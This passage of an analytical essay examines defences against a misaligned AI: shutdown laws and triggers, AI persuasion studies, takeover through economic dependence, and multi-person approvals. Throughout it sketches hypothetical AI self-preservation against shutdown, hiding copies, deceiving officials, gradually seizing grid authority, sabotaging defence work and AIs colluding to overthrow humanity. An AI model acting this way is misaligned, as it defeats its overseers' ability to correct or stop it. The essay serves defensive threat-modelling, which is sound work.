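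If an AI had its own solar-powered site, shutting down the grid would mostly harm people. Vermeer considers an AI that can survive without human maintainers the most dangerous case, and he warns that people might cripple the systems they need to fight it. Someone would have to find the site and disconnect it in person. Ten hectares of panels are easy to see from the air, but searchers would need vehicles, fuel and working radios, which is another reason not to black out the whole country. An AI spread across thousands of household solar systems would be much harder to find.

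This objection will become stronger as robots improve. Mining, refining and chipmaking are much harder to automate than maintenance, so for now an AI that lost its human suppliers would slowly run out of parts. But if people can survive only a few weeks of the shutdown, the AI could outlast them.

### Who gives the order

In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the bill, the secretary of Homeland Security would order a shutdown, and the company running the model would carry it out. The possible triggers include an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction and unintended AI behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Orders would have to be proportionate, starting with measures such as limiting access. The bill covers only systems that would cost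 more than $100 million in computing to train and that earn at least $500 million a year, so it would not apply to many of the small operators who might be running an escaped copy.

According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), companies that defied an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the magazine that officials were far more likely to misuse the power than to stop an emergency with it. This worry is reasonable for orders to close a whole service, but weaker for an order to isolate one escaped model.

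The bill had stalled by late September, and California's governor had asked a panel of experts to study the idea, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. In November, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, still described the US measures as proposals. They argue that officials need to know the source of an incident, the least disruptive way to halt it and who controls the means to do so. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its source.

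### False alarms and provoked shutdowns

Automatic triggers would avoid such delays, but they would sometimes be wrong. Suppose an incident that justifies cutting the power has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and an automatic trigger catches 95% of real incidents but goes off by mistake in 5% of the other years. When it goes off, there is only a 16% chance that the incident is real. Gruetzemacher therefore wants class 2 shutdowns to require very confident verification and approval at the highest political level.

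Circuit-breakers can also worsen the panic they are meant to stop. China introduced one for its stock market in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. It had halted trading on two days, and investors appeared to be rushing to sell before the next halt.

An attacker may want defenders to shut their own systems down. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and filling stations ran dry across several states. The criminals wanted a ransom, but an AI that wanted a fuel shortage could copy the method, since carrying out a convincing intrusion is often easier than breaking the pipeline.

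Safety rules can make it easier for an attacker to trigger a shutdown. Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers to disconnect by default if someone tampers with them, so an attacker could cause a disconnection just by tampering. He also suggests operators may need standing instructions to shut down infrastructure if they can't reach the people in charge. An attacker could then shut down a country's infrastructure by cutting its leaders' phone lines. Requiring operators to try several independent channels first, and to confirm the danger with someone at the site, would make that harder.

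Preparation also makes it less useful for an attacker to provoke a shutdown. If preparation reduced a blackout's death toll from 300,000 to 30,000, an attacker who provoked one by faking an intrusion would achieve a tenth as much, though the result would still be terrible. Smaller shutdowns are safer in this respect, because mistakenly closing one data centre does little harm and staff can reopen it the same day.

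### How much leverage a shutdown removes

A shutdown limits the harm a rogue AI can do if the AI still depends on machines that people can reach and they act before it releases a pathogen or launches drones. How much a shutdown helps also depends on how well the public can live through it. An AI that believes people would switch it off has to take extra steps first, such as hiding copies of itself, obtaining its own power supply or deceiving everyone who could order the shutdown.

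The triggers for a shutdown need to be chosen carefully, because an AI that has already crossed one, for instance by hiding an ability, has as little to lose by attacking as an AI awaiting replacement. A credible promise to start with limited measures, such as restricting its access, would give it more reason not to attack.

After a shutdown, copies of the AI can return, weapons already released keep working, and an AI with its own power supply can wait for the shutdown to end. An attacker can also provoke a shutdown for the damage it does, or persuade the people in charge never to order one.

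## Takeover by persuasion and economic dependence

The ability to shut down an AI doesn't help if the AI can persuade officials not to use it. The same objection applies to the grid islands, food stores and respirators discussed earlier. They limit what an AI can destroy, and therefore what it can extort, but without destroying anything, an AI might still gain power that humans can't take back.

Harm tolerance could push an AI toward a peaceful takeover. If preparations cut the chance of a violent takeover succeeding from 0.73 to 0.36, as in the earlier example, a peaceful route with a 0.5 chance becomes the better choice. Failure is also less harmful to the AI on a peaceful route. Officials who reject one piece of advice will probably keep using the adviser, but people would likely switch off an AI they caught attacking the grid.

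### How an AI could gain power peacefully

Suppose an AI advises an energy ministry and wants control of the national grid. It could get there by persuasion:

1. It gives good advice for two years, until officials consult it before anyone else.
2. It suggests approving routine grid work itself, because waiting for signatures causes delays.
3. After a year without accidents, it argues that the engineers who check its approvals would be more useful elsewhere.
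4. It drafts a law to make the arrangement permanent, and gives each member of parliament the arguments most likely to win that member's vote.

No step is illegal, and officials could defend each one in public. Callbacks and code sheets don't help, since the AI isn't impersonating anyone.

Economic dependence can lead to the same result without anyone deciding that the AI should be in charge. A haulage company lets an AI plan its routes and cuts its costs by 3%, and its rivals soon do the same. The human planners retire, and nobody trains new ones. Ten years later the company can't run its lorries without the AI, so it accepts new terms, such as letting the AI choose its suppliers.

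The company will accept any terms that cost it less than leaving would, and a country is in the same position. On the earlier scale, handing over control of the government causes a harm of 80. Giving up the AI might cause a harm of 30 after two years of use, 60 after six and 90 after ten. If so, after ten years people would lose less by handing over control than by giving up the AI, even though the AI has threatened nobody.

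The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described both possibilities in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected influence-seeking AI systems to gain influence at first by being useful and looking harmless. They might earn money for their owners, give sensible policy advice and help people feel happy. Years later, military leaders might issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. Christiano also thought people might never reach a point where they agreed that something had gone wrong, because for a while they really would be getting richer.

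### How persuasive AI is

Kobi Hackenburg, who works at Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, has run three large studies of AI persuasion with different colleagues. The earliest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after chatting with a model that argued for it. A control group had no such conversation.

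Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person never added more than one point. The researchers also trained a scoring model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the best score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial one. So persuasive AI would still be widely available even if companies restricted access to their strongest models.

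This training method fits the worry in Christiano's essay that trial and error works for goals people can measure quickly, such as changing someone's opinion, but not for helping them work out what is true. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The first three of their four experiments used the same before-and-after ratings on ten British policy questions. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

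| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
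| AI | A prompt to supply information | About 13 |

No individual persuader did better than the AI's average. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

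That result suggests a simple precaution. A minister could receive an AI's advice as one page, read it with colleagues and wait a day before deciding, instead of chatting with the AI for an hour. Nobody has tested this on ministers, but it would limit the flow of claims in a similar way.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the change in opinion remained a month later. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

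### From a changed opinion to surrendered power

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving people information was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The AI changed the views of people who disagreed with a petition, but the additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

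An AI seeking power may find it most useful to talk to officials who already want to give it more authority. If those officials controlled the decision, it would not have to persuade its opponents.

The debater study also included a test with real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

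None of this shows that an AI could persuade a government to surrender power. Giving away 21 pence of an unexpected bonus costs almost nothing, whereas a minister who signs away control of the grid risks a career and perhaps the country. Ministers also have lawyers, rivals and journalists watching them, while the participants were alone with one stranger and were paid to take part. But the conversations lasted only about 10 to 14 minutes, and an AI adviser could talk to the same official every day for years and build trust by being right. The experiments did not test the effect of such long-term contact.

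The fading of persuasion's effects is also less reassuring when a decision is final. Suppose 45% of voters support a permanent transfer of powers to an AI and 55% oppose it. In the debater study, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. If that held in a referendum, an AI that spoke to one in five opponents just before the vote would raise support to 50.3%, enough to pass the measure. Most of those voters might change their minds again within a year, but they could no longer reverse the transfer.

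The example favours the AI, because the debaters had chosen issues they thought were easy to argue, and a real campaign would include opposing arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also think that reaching people may matter more than persuading them well, because few voters will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. But the example shows the value of voting twice. Sweden changes its constitution only if parliament approves the same text twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule for handing powers to AI would give opinions time to settle, although an AI that kept talking to voters between the votes could renew its effect.

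### Losing influence without an attacker

People can become dependent on AI without any AI seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if each AI system did what its owner asked. They say that economies and states serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. American workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

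If AI does most of that work, governments and companies will have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which tend to listen less to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government with automated police and tax revenue from AI companies would depend on its citizens even less. People might become better off while losing influence, or they might eventually struggle to afford land and energy because AI companies can pay more.

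Competition makes economic dependence on AI hard to resist. Suppose a company's profit is 4% of its sales, and keeping enough staff to work without AI would cost 3% of sales. Keeping them would cut its profit by three quarters, and a rival without them could undercut its prices. A law could require every company in the country to keep such staff, but it would not apply to foreign competitors. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mainly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

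Voters could use the state to rein in companies, for example by taxing AI and sharing out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift people's dependence from companies to the state. Citizens who live on state payments have little leverage over their government, so their security depends on its willingness to protect them. This is a good objection to relying on payments alone. It is weaker against policies adopted while governments still need people's work and taxes, because voters could then protect their rights as well as their incomes.

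*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in Kulveit and colleagues' account and in a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters because if AI stops improving once it can do 70% of a country's work, companies still have to hire people for the other 30%, and those people can still strike. The disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues fear requires AI to replace people in nearly every role, including guarding and repairing the AI.

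The two accounts also have different implications for harm tolerance. Kasirzadeh describes many small disruptions that weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in much the same way. Stockpiles and grid islands could help a country through that final shock. Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline that may involve no shock, so a country might never have occasion to use its stockpiles.

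### What tolerance could mean here

A country can tolerate a blackout by absorbing the damage and then repairing it. This approach is harder to apply when a country has slowly handed its decisions to an AI, because there is no damaged equipment to replace and no clear date when the attack began. The AI may also be running the backup systems meant to protect people from it, such as grid islands and food depots.

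The closest equivalent to surviving an attack is being able to take decisions back from AI systems with losses people will accept. This requires people who still know how to do the work. If 10% of a water company's skilled operators leave each year and nobody replaces them, 59% remain after five years and fewer than half after seven. If the company needs half its original number of operators to run by hand, it has less than seven years to switch back. Hiring trainees equal to 5% of the original workforce each year would keep the number from falling below half.

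| Measure | How it limits persuasion | How it limits dependence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual alternatives | Officials can reject the AI's advice without stopping a service | Stopping the AI costs less | Staff forget skills they rarely use |
| Competing suppliers | Officials can ask for a second opinion | A customer can switch | The suppliers' models make the same mistakes, or neither has room for the other's customers |
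| Reversible delegation | A bad decision expires unless someone renews it | People regularly review what they have handed over | Renewal becomes a formality |
| Tested exit plans | Officials know what refusing would cost | Tests reveal tasks that nobody else can do | The AI writes the plan or behaves well on test days |
| Dispersed authority | The AI has to persuade many people | One contract can't cover everything | Everyone uses the same adviser |

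Whether parliament can take back authority it has delegated to an AI depends partly on what happens when parliament doesn't act. If the authority continues until parliament cancels it, the AI can keep it just by keeping parliament divided. It is harder to keep if it expires every two years unless parliament renews it, because the AI then has to win every vote. If the AI has an 80% chance of winning each vote, its chance of winning the five in a row needed to keep its authority beyond ten years is about 33%. Parliament also needs a working alternative to the AI, because a renewal vote offers little protection if refusing would close the hospitals.

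Competing suppliers help only if they have spare capacity. If two AI companies each run half of a country's hospitals and have no spare capacity, neither can replace the other. Their models may also share weaknesses, as in the tests where two models that both got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer.

The Australian guidance that asks operators to be able to run essential services for three months without outside networks is a precedent for exit tests. An operator whose AI runs in a distant data centre would have to do without it during such a test. If the AI runs on the operator's own machines, the test has to include switching off those machines too. A first test lasting a weekend would reveal many problems without risking a long failure.

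Someone also has to decide in advance when dependence has gone too far. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision and how complex laws have become. A regulator could turn such measures into limits, for example by forbidding a water company to automate further until it passes a test of operating without AI. People would then have to act at a set point even if there were no attack to respond to, provided that the AI doesn't supply the figures.

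### Several people must agree

To guard against persuasion, Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend requiring several people to approve a critical action. They also suggest shared-secret schemes, which split a key into pieces so that nobody can use it alone. An AI with an independent 50% chance of persuading each of five people has a 1 in 32 chance of persuading them all.

There is little direct evidence on how well people resist persuasion by an AI. In the early 2000s, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ran informal experiments in which he played an AI locked in a computer and tried to talk a volunteer guard into letting it out. He succeeded only some of the time and kept the conversations private, so it is hard to learn much from them except that a single guard is not reliable.

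The same rule can protect an AI from being switched off. If all five people have to approve a shutdown, the AI needs to persuade only one of them to refuse. The table again uses a 50% chance of persuading each person.

| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that the AI gains a new power | Chance that the AI blocks an order to remove one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 4 | 19% | 81% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
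| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 1 | 97% | 3% |

So it makes sense to require all five people to agree before an AI gets more power, but only two to take some away. The two-person rule would suit small steps, such as returning one task to human staff for a week. It would be dangerous for cutting off a whole country's electricity, since an AI trying to cause a blackout could usually find two people to order it.

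The 1 in 32 figure depends on the five people deciding separately. If they read the same AI-written summary before voting, and it has a 30% chance of convincing them all, the AI's overall chance of success rises to 32%, about ten times as high. A shared boss or news source could have a similar effect. Like the two officials checking an order, the five should decide separately. They should also work from different sources, and at least one should not use AI advice.

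An attacker that fails with one group can try others. With a 1 in 32 chance per group, it is more likely than not to succeed at least once in 22 groups. Reporting lowers those odds. Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time, moves to a new group whenever someone refuses, and is shut down everywhere after a single report. If half of those who refuse also report the attempt, the AI's chance of ever succeeding is about 6%, however many groups it can approach. If only one in ten reports it, the chance is about 24%.

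Someone whom an AI asks to open a weapons store is likely to report it. People are much less likely to report an adviser for recommending a slightly worse policy, because bad advice is common and mostly innocent. Requiring approval from several people therefore protects best against sudden, obviously dangerous requests and worst against the slow steps in the energy ministry example.

Human approval is also hard to scale. A country might have 10,000 substations, waterworks, laboratories and weapons depots where one wrong action could kill many people. Keeping five approvers on duty at each around the clock would take roughly 250,000 people. Self-driving cars and food factories could also do great harm, and many of their decisions happen too fast for anyone to approve. A more realistic approach is to have several people approve a few hundred actions that can't be undone, and to set fixed limits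 on machines elsewhere, such as a maximum chlorine dose.

### Varied sources and personal AI advisers

If an AI persuades enough people that defence is unnecessary, they won't build any of these protections. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin warns that an AI could convince people that they have nothing to fear and that anyone preparing defences is a criminal. One of the two remedies he suggests is a more varied set of information sources, so that no single system decides what everyone sees. He thinks the internet is already becoming more fragmented and welcomes this, although the process is chaotic.

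His other remedy is to give individuals an AI that runs on their own devices and works only for them. A person facing a very capable persuader would then have the help of a slightly less capable analyst. He cites a Taiwanese app that checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours on the user's phone. Getting everyone to use such an AI would take too long in a fast scenario, so he would start with politicians, civil servants, and the programmers and managers whose decisions matter most.

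Starting with decision-makers partly addresses the worry about scale, because equipping 50,000 officials to resist persuasion is much easier than equipping 50 million citizens. An AI would also need those officials to gain legal authority. However, voters elect many of them, and an official who resists an AI's arguments may lose the next election to someone who accepts them.

It isn't clear how much a personal analyst would help. Catching false claims would remove one advantage of a careless persuader, but true claims persuade just as well, and an AI could mislead someone by leaving things out. The analyst would have to supply the missing arguments, and the person would have to read them. People might also come to trust the analyst completely, in which case whoever controls it would control what they believe. The persuasion experiments don't settle the question because participants faced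 the persuader without an analyst.

Varied sources have a similar weakness, because ten newspapers that all use the same AI to write their summaries count as one source. People who have split into separate information bubbles may also find it harder to agree on any defence. Variety helps most when some sources get their facts independently, for example by sending a reporter to the power station.

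### Which parts of the objection hold

The objection is right about persuasion. Manual controls and off switches are useless if the people in charge like the AI's decisions and voters agree. Slow decisions, expiring powers and independent advice can make a handover harder, but they are ordinary safeguards of good government more than ways to survive harm. In the experiments, current AI changed opinions better than experts did in short text conversations. This doesn't establish that it can obtain lasting authority, though a much more capable AI might do better.

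The objection is only partly right about dependence. An AI that runs a country's water and food supply can threaten to stop working, which is extortion like any other. If stopping would do 90 in harm, people may give the AI control of the government, but if staff could restore basic services by hand and reduce the harm to 30, people could refuse. The measures against physical damage help here too. A nine-month grain reserve like Finland's could feed people while a country rebuilt its food distribution to work without the AI, provided that the AI wasn't running the grain stores.

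Economic dependence also takes years to build, which suits a patient AI with a secure position. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months would have to rely on persuasion or force instead, and the most useful person to persuade would be whoever decides on the replacement.

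## Whether the defences can be built in time and kept from the attacker

Grid islands, respirators and trained manual operators help only if they exist before the attack. Some take years to build, and AI systems will probably do a growing share of the work, possibly including the system that carries out the attack.

### Three preconditions

Buterin argues that people could deny a misaligned AI a clean victory, but only if three things hold. He lists them in *My response to AI 2027*:

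- Local authorities run physical security, including defences against germs and drones, and the attacker doesn't control all of them.
- The attacker can't hack the defences of every other country or city and disable them at once.
- The attacker doesn't control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin thinks security may or may not end up under local control. Only some police forces answer to a strong national command. Governments that rebuild their security around AI might all depend on one company, or they might choose locally developed and open-source systems.

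He admits he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. At first, an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder will find many flaws. Once everyone has such tools, developers can run them before releasing a program, and the software that keeps people alive should end up with almost no exploitable flaws. If millions of superintelligent copies couldn't manage that, he argues, superintelligence would be much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes.

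This is a good argument about new software, but a controller installed in a substation 20 years ago keeps its flaws until a crew replaces or updates it, so an attacker could have years to exploit them. The preconditions can also fail together. If a country's police, drones and water companies all run on one supplier's AI, an attacker that controls that AI makes the first two fail at once.

### Would an AI build defences against itself?

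Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong with annotations. In that post, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular weapon, but doubts that anyone trustworthy would be left to do the preparing. He imagines the leading AI companies absorbing or crushing their rivals in 2028, so that misaligned AIs or their offshoots develop nearly all new technology. Another researcher, Abram Demski, points out that these AIs could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a poor version. He adds that having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

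Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could lead to seizures of power, replied that sabotage is risky for the AI. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts have a great idea that the AI left out, the company has some evidence of misalignment and can train against it.

Kokotajlo thinks such evidence would persuade too few people. He compares it to asking outside experts to list what OpenAI should do to keep power from becoming too concentrated. OpenAI would probably be doing few of the things on the list, but most people wouldn't conclude that it was acting in bad faith.

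An example with invented numbers shows why he might be right. Suppose the AI withholds five good ideas and the experts have a 40% chance of finding each. They will find at least one 92% of the time. But an honest AI overlooks things too, and if the experts would catch it missing something half the time, one catch raises the probability that the AI is withholding ideas from 10% to only 17%. Catches in five unrelated fields would raise it to about 70%, so Davidson's test needs many repetitions and someone to record the results.

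Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, argued that a company would have real influence over its own AI if the whole company were pressing it for defences. Kokotajlo accepted that this would differ from the situation he had been imagining, in which leaders trusted the AI and worried about China and terrorists rather than about the AI.

The sabotage objection is much stronger for defences that are hard to check. An engineer can test an air filter with a particle counter, whoever designed it, and anyone can weigh the grain in a warehouse. But a hidden flaw in software may show up only when the attacker triggers it, and a flaw in a treatment that alters the immune system might take years to appear. A government that distrusts its AI should therefore rely most on defences that ordinary engineers can check.

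Checking the equipment doesn't stop an attacker from finding out who owns it. Viliam, a LessWrong commenter, suggests that an attacker could make a virus that gets past standard filters, and could also list the people who use filters and kill them by other means. The virus would be hard to make because good filters trap particles of every size, but an attacker could easily compile the list from sales records unless a government gave the equipment to everyone.

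### Defender AIs that might not defend

Many hopes for defence rest on good AIs stopping bad ones. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) expects this to fail in many scenarios. Attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust a good AI enough to give it the freedom it needs, and defenders may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or societal resilience would solve these problems. The options he thinks might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building human-level general AI, or letting friendly AIs act without accepting human correction. He doesn't expect people to adopt them.

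Several AIs are no safer than one if they are all misaligned. Finnveden thinks misaligned superintelligent AIs would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Shared mistakes also weaken redundant monitors, but these AIs would be failing together deliberately.

Davidson asks why the AIs wouldn't make deals with people instead. One AI could report all the others in exchange for a reward, and people can write contracts that courts enforce. AIs that are lying and breaking the law to seize power have less reason to trust each other's promises.

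How much people would have to offer an AI to inform on a plot depends on what the AI wants. Suppose three AIs plot to split the world equally and have a 90% chance of success, so each can expect 30% of the world on average. An AI that wants as much as possible would inform on the others only for more than 30%, and Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer that much. An AI that is nearly satisfied with a little might value 1% of the world at 90 out of 100 and a third of it at 95. It would value the plot at 0.9 × 95, or about 86, so it would do better to accept a guaranteed 1%.

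Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, objects that people couldn't verify or enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would betray them once they stopped being useful. This is a serious problem for a permanent bargain, but it matters less for a single act of informing if people can check the evidence themselves, as they could with a hidden server.

Defender AIs have to obey the law, while an attacking AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, spend stolen money and blackmail people, as Barten and Martin (2025) point out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. A defender AI's owners are liable for what it does. The paper compares five legal forms a defender AI could take.

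| Form | What it could do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Has few powers beyond its clients' own servers |
| Police | Act against lawbreakers at home | Has to wait for a crime, and stops at the border |
| Army | Act abroad | Can't normally act against citizens, and may start a war |
| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | May cause a crisis if discovered |
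| Adviser to the head of government | Anything the constitution allows | Needs very reliable alignment and perhaps a democratic mandate |

An AI police force would have no grounds to act against an attacker that gains power legally, like the energy adviser in the earlier example. Defenders have advantages too, including public credibility, lawful access to money and staff, and help from the authorities. Barten and Martin still rate biology as strongly favouring the attacker and cybersecurity as moderately favouring it, though they call these ratings speculative. AI helped write about half of their post.

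Most harm-tolerance measures avoid the legal problem because they are passive. Nobody needs a warrant to fill a grain store or fit a filter.

### Two and a half years for a transformer

AI has been improving much faster than people can build most physical defences. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. In July 2025 Buterin wrote that this length was doubling roughly every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80% success rate.

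Average waiting times for transformers rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* puts the average for large power transformers at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, though it notes that some orders arrive much sooner. Transformers that connect power stations to the grid took more than 160 weeks by early 2026, according to ColoradoBiz.

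During a 128-week wait for a transformer, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow about 18-fold at Buterin's rate, 130-fold at the UK institute's and 1,000-fold at METR's. These figures are extrapolations rather than forecasts. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and completing long software tasks doesn't show that an AI could take over a country. Still, a utility that orders a spare transformer today will probably receive it when AI is far more capable.

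The AI boom is lengthening the wait for electrical equipment. Wood Mackenzie's analysts, cited by ColoradoBiz, think data centres could account for 40% of the electrical equipment market in accelerated scenarios, up from under 2% in 2020. In Trapnell (2026), *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University says data-centre developers can pay extra for speed, so utilities have to outbid them. His team expects American supplies to fall well behind demand as early as 2027 and thinks acute shortages are possible by 2030.

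An attacker could make the shortage worse. Only one American company makes the special steel used in transformer cores. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* estimates that disruptions to key parts could cut the available capacity of new grid-connected equipment by 7% to 31% by 2030. Data centres with their own generators need many of the same parts.

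Upgrading commercial buildings would also be slow, because the United States has about six million of them. If 5,000 crews each fitted one building a week with better air cleaning, they would finish the 60,000 most important in 12 weeks and all six million in 23 years. Portable plug-in air cleaners would be much faster to install. A factory making 50,000 reusable respirators a day would need 320 days to supply 16 million essential workers.

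| Measure | Rough time | What limits it | Needs advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sheets, paper plans, shutdown drills | Weeks | Getting the right people to meet | No |
| Clean air in the most important buildings | Months | Installers and equipment | No |
| Respirators for essential workers | About a year | Factory output | No |
| Spare large transformers | 2.5 to 3 years | Factory capacity and steel | No |
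| Enough staff to run services by hand | Years | Recruits and training | No |
| Fixing flaws in critical software | Weeks for some programs, years for old controllers | Equipment that is hard to update | Probably, against an AI attacker |
| Personal AI analysts | Months, once a trustworthy model exists | Knowing which model to trust | Yes |
| New immune treatments within days of an outbreak | Unknown | Research and safety trials | Probably |

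Most of the measures on this list don't need AI, so a misaligned AI can't sabotage their design, and people can start on them now. They include several of the slowest to build. If an AI capable of takeover is two years away, a country that starts today can have code sheets, respirators and clean air in its hospitals, but not a new stock of large transformers. If it is ten years away, the country can have nearly everything on the list that doesn't depend on new research.

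Experts disagree widely about how quickly AI will advance and change society. Krueger, an AI safety researcher who argues against relying on resilience, expects AI to surpass people across the board in roughly five years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI to begin improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades, because organisations are slow to change. They cite electric power, which did not raise factory productivity much until nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened.

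The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of AI adoption, not the most careful, and cites a survey in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But lawyers only had to open a website to start using AI. This suggests that AI tools can spread in months while physical defences such as filters and transformers still take years to put in place. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI.

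### How much a six-month lead matters

Buterin hopes the second-strongest AI could protect buildings in time, but that depends on how far it is behind the strongest. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind the leader would still lose, because the leader could think of a strategy the weaker AI had missed or undermine its work. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months.

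Davidson considers a six-month lag tolerable because both physical defences and a takeover would take years. He is right about construction. If each side needs two and a half years to build, a defender that starts six months late finishes six months late, and most of its filters are in place before the attacker's factories are ready. But six months is a long time in hacking, planning and persuasion. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, the leading AI can handle tasks almost three times as long as its rival.

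Speed also matters less for surviving an attack than for winning a war. Kokotajlo accepts that defences like Buterin's could prevent a single decisive strike, but stopping the AI from winning the war that follows is harder. For example, a French power grid that no AI can hack doesn't help France defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

### Who is paying

Some public money goes to these problems. In August 2025 DARPA, which ran the Plum Island grid exercises, awarded $8.5 million to the three best teams in a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The UK's seed grants for societal resilience are smaller still. According to RAND, the White House declared a national emergency in August 2026 over threats from foreign-made grid equipment, but the declaration does not itself increase the supply of transformers.

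In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets companies use its Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software, and promised up to $100 million in credits for its use. OpenAI runs a grant programme for cyber defence. Kapoor and Narayanan call both efforts important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies also need help. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge could change this if much of it goes to resilience.

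The laboratories' programmes and DARPA's contest all concern software, where AI companies have the most to offer and results come quickly. The large sums for physical equipment come from businesses with other aims. American investor-owned utilities expected to invest nearly $208 billion in 2025, up from about $140 billion in 2020, according to the National Law Review. That money is for expanding and modernising the grid, and little of it will pay for spare transformers unless a regulator requires it.

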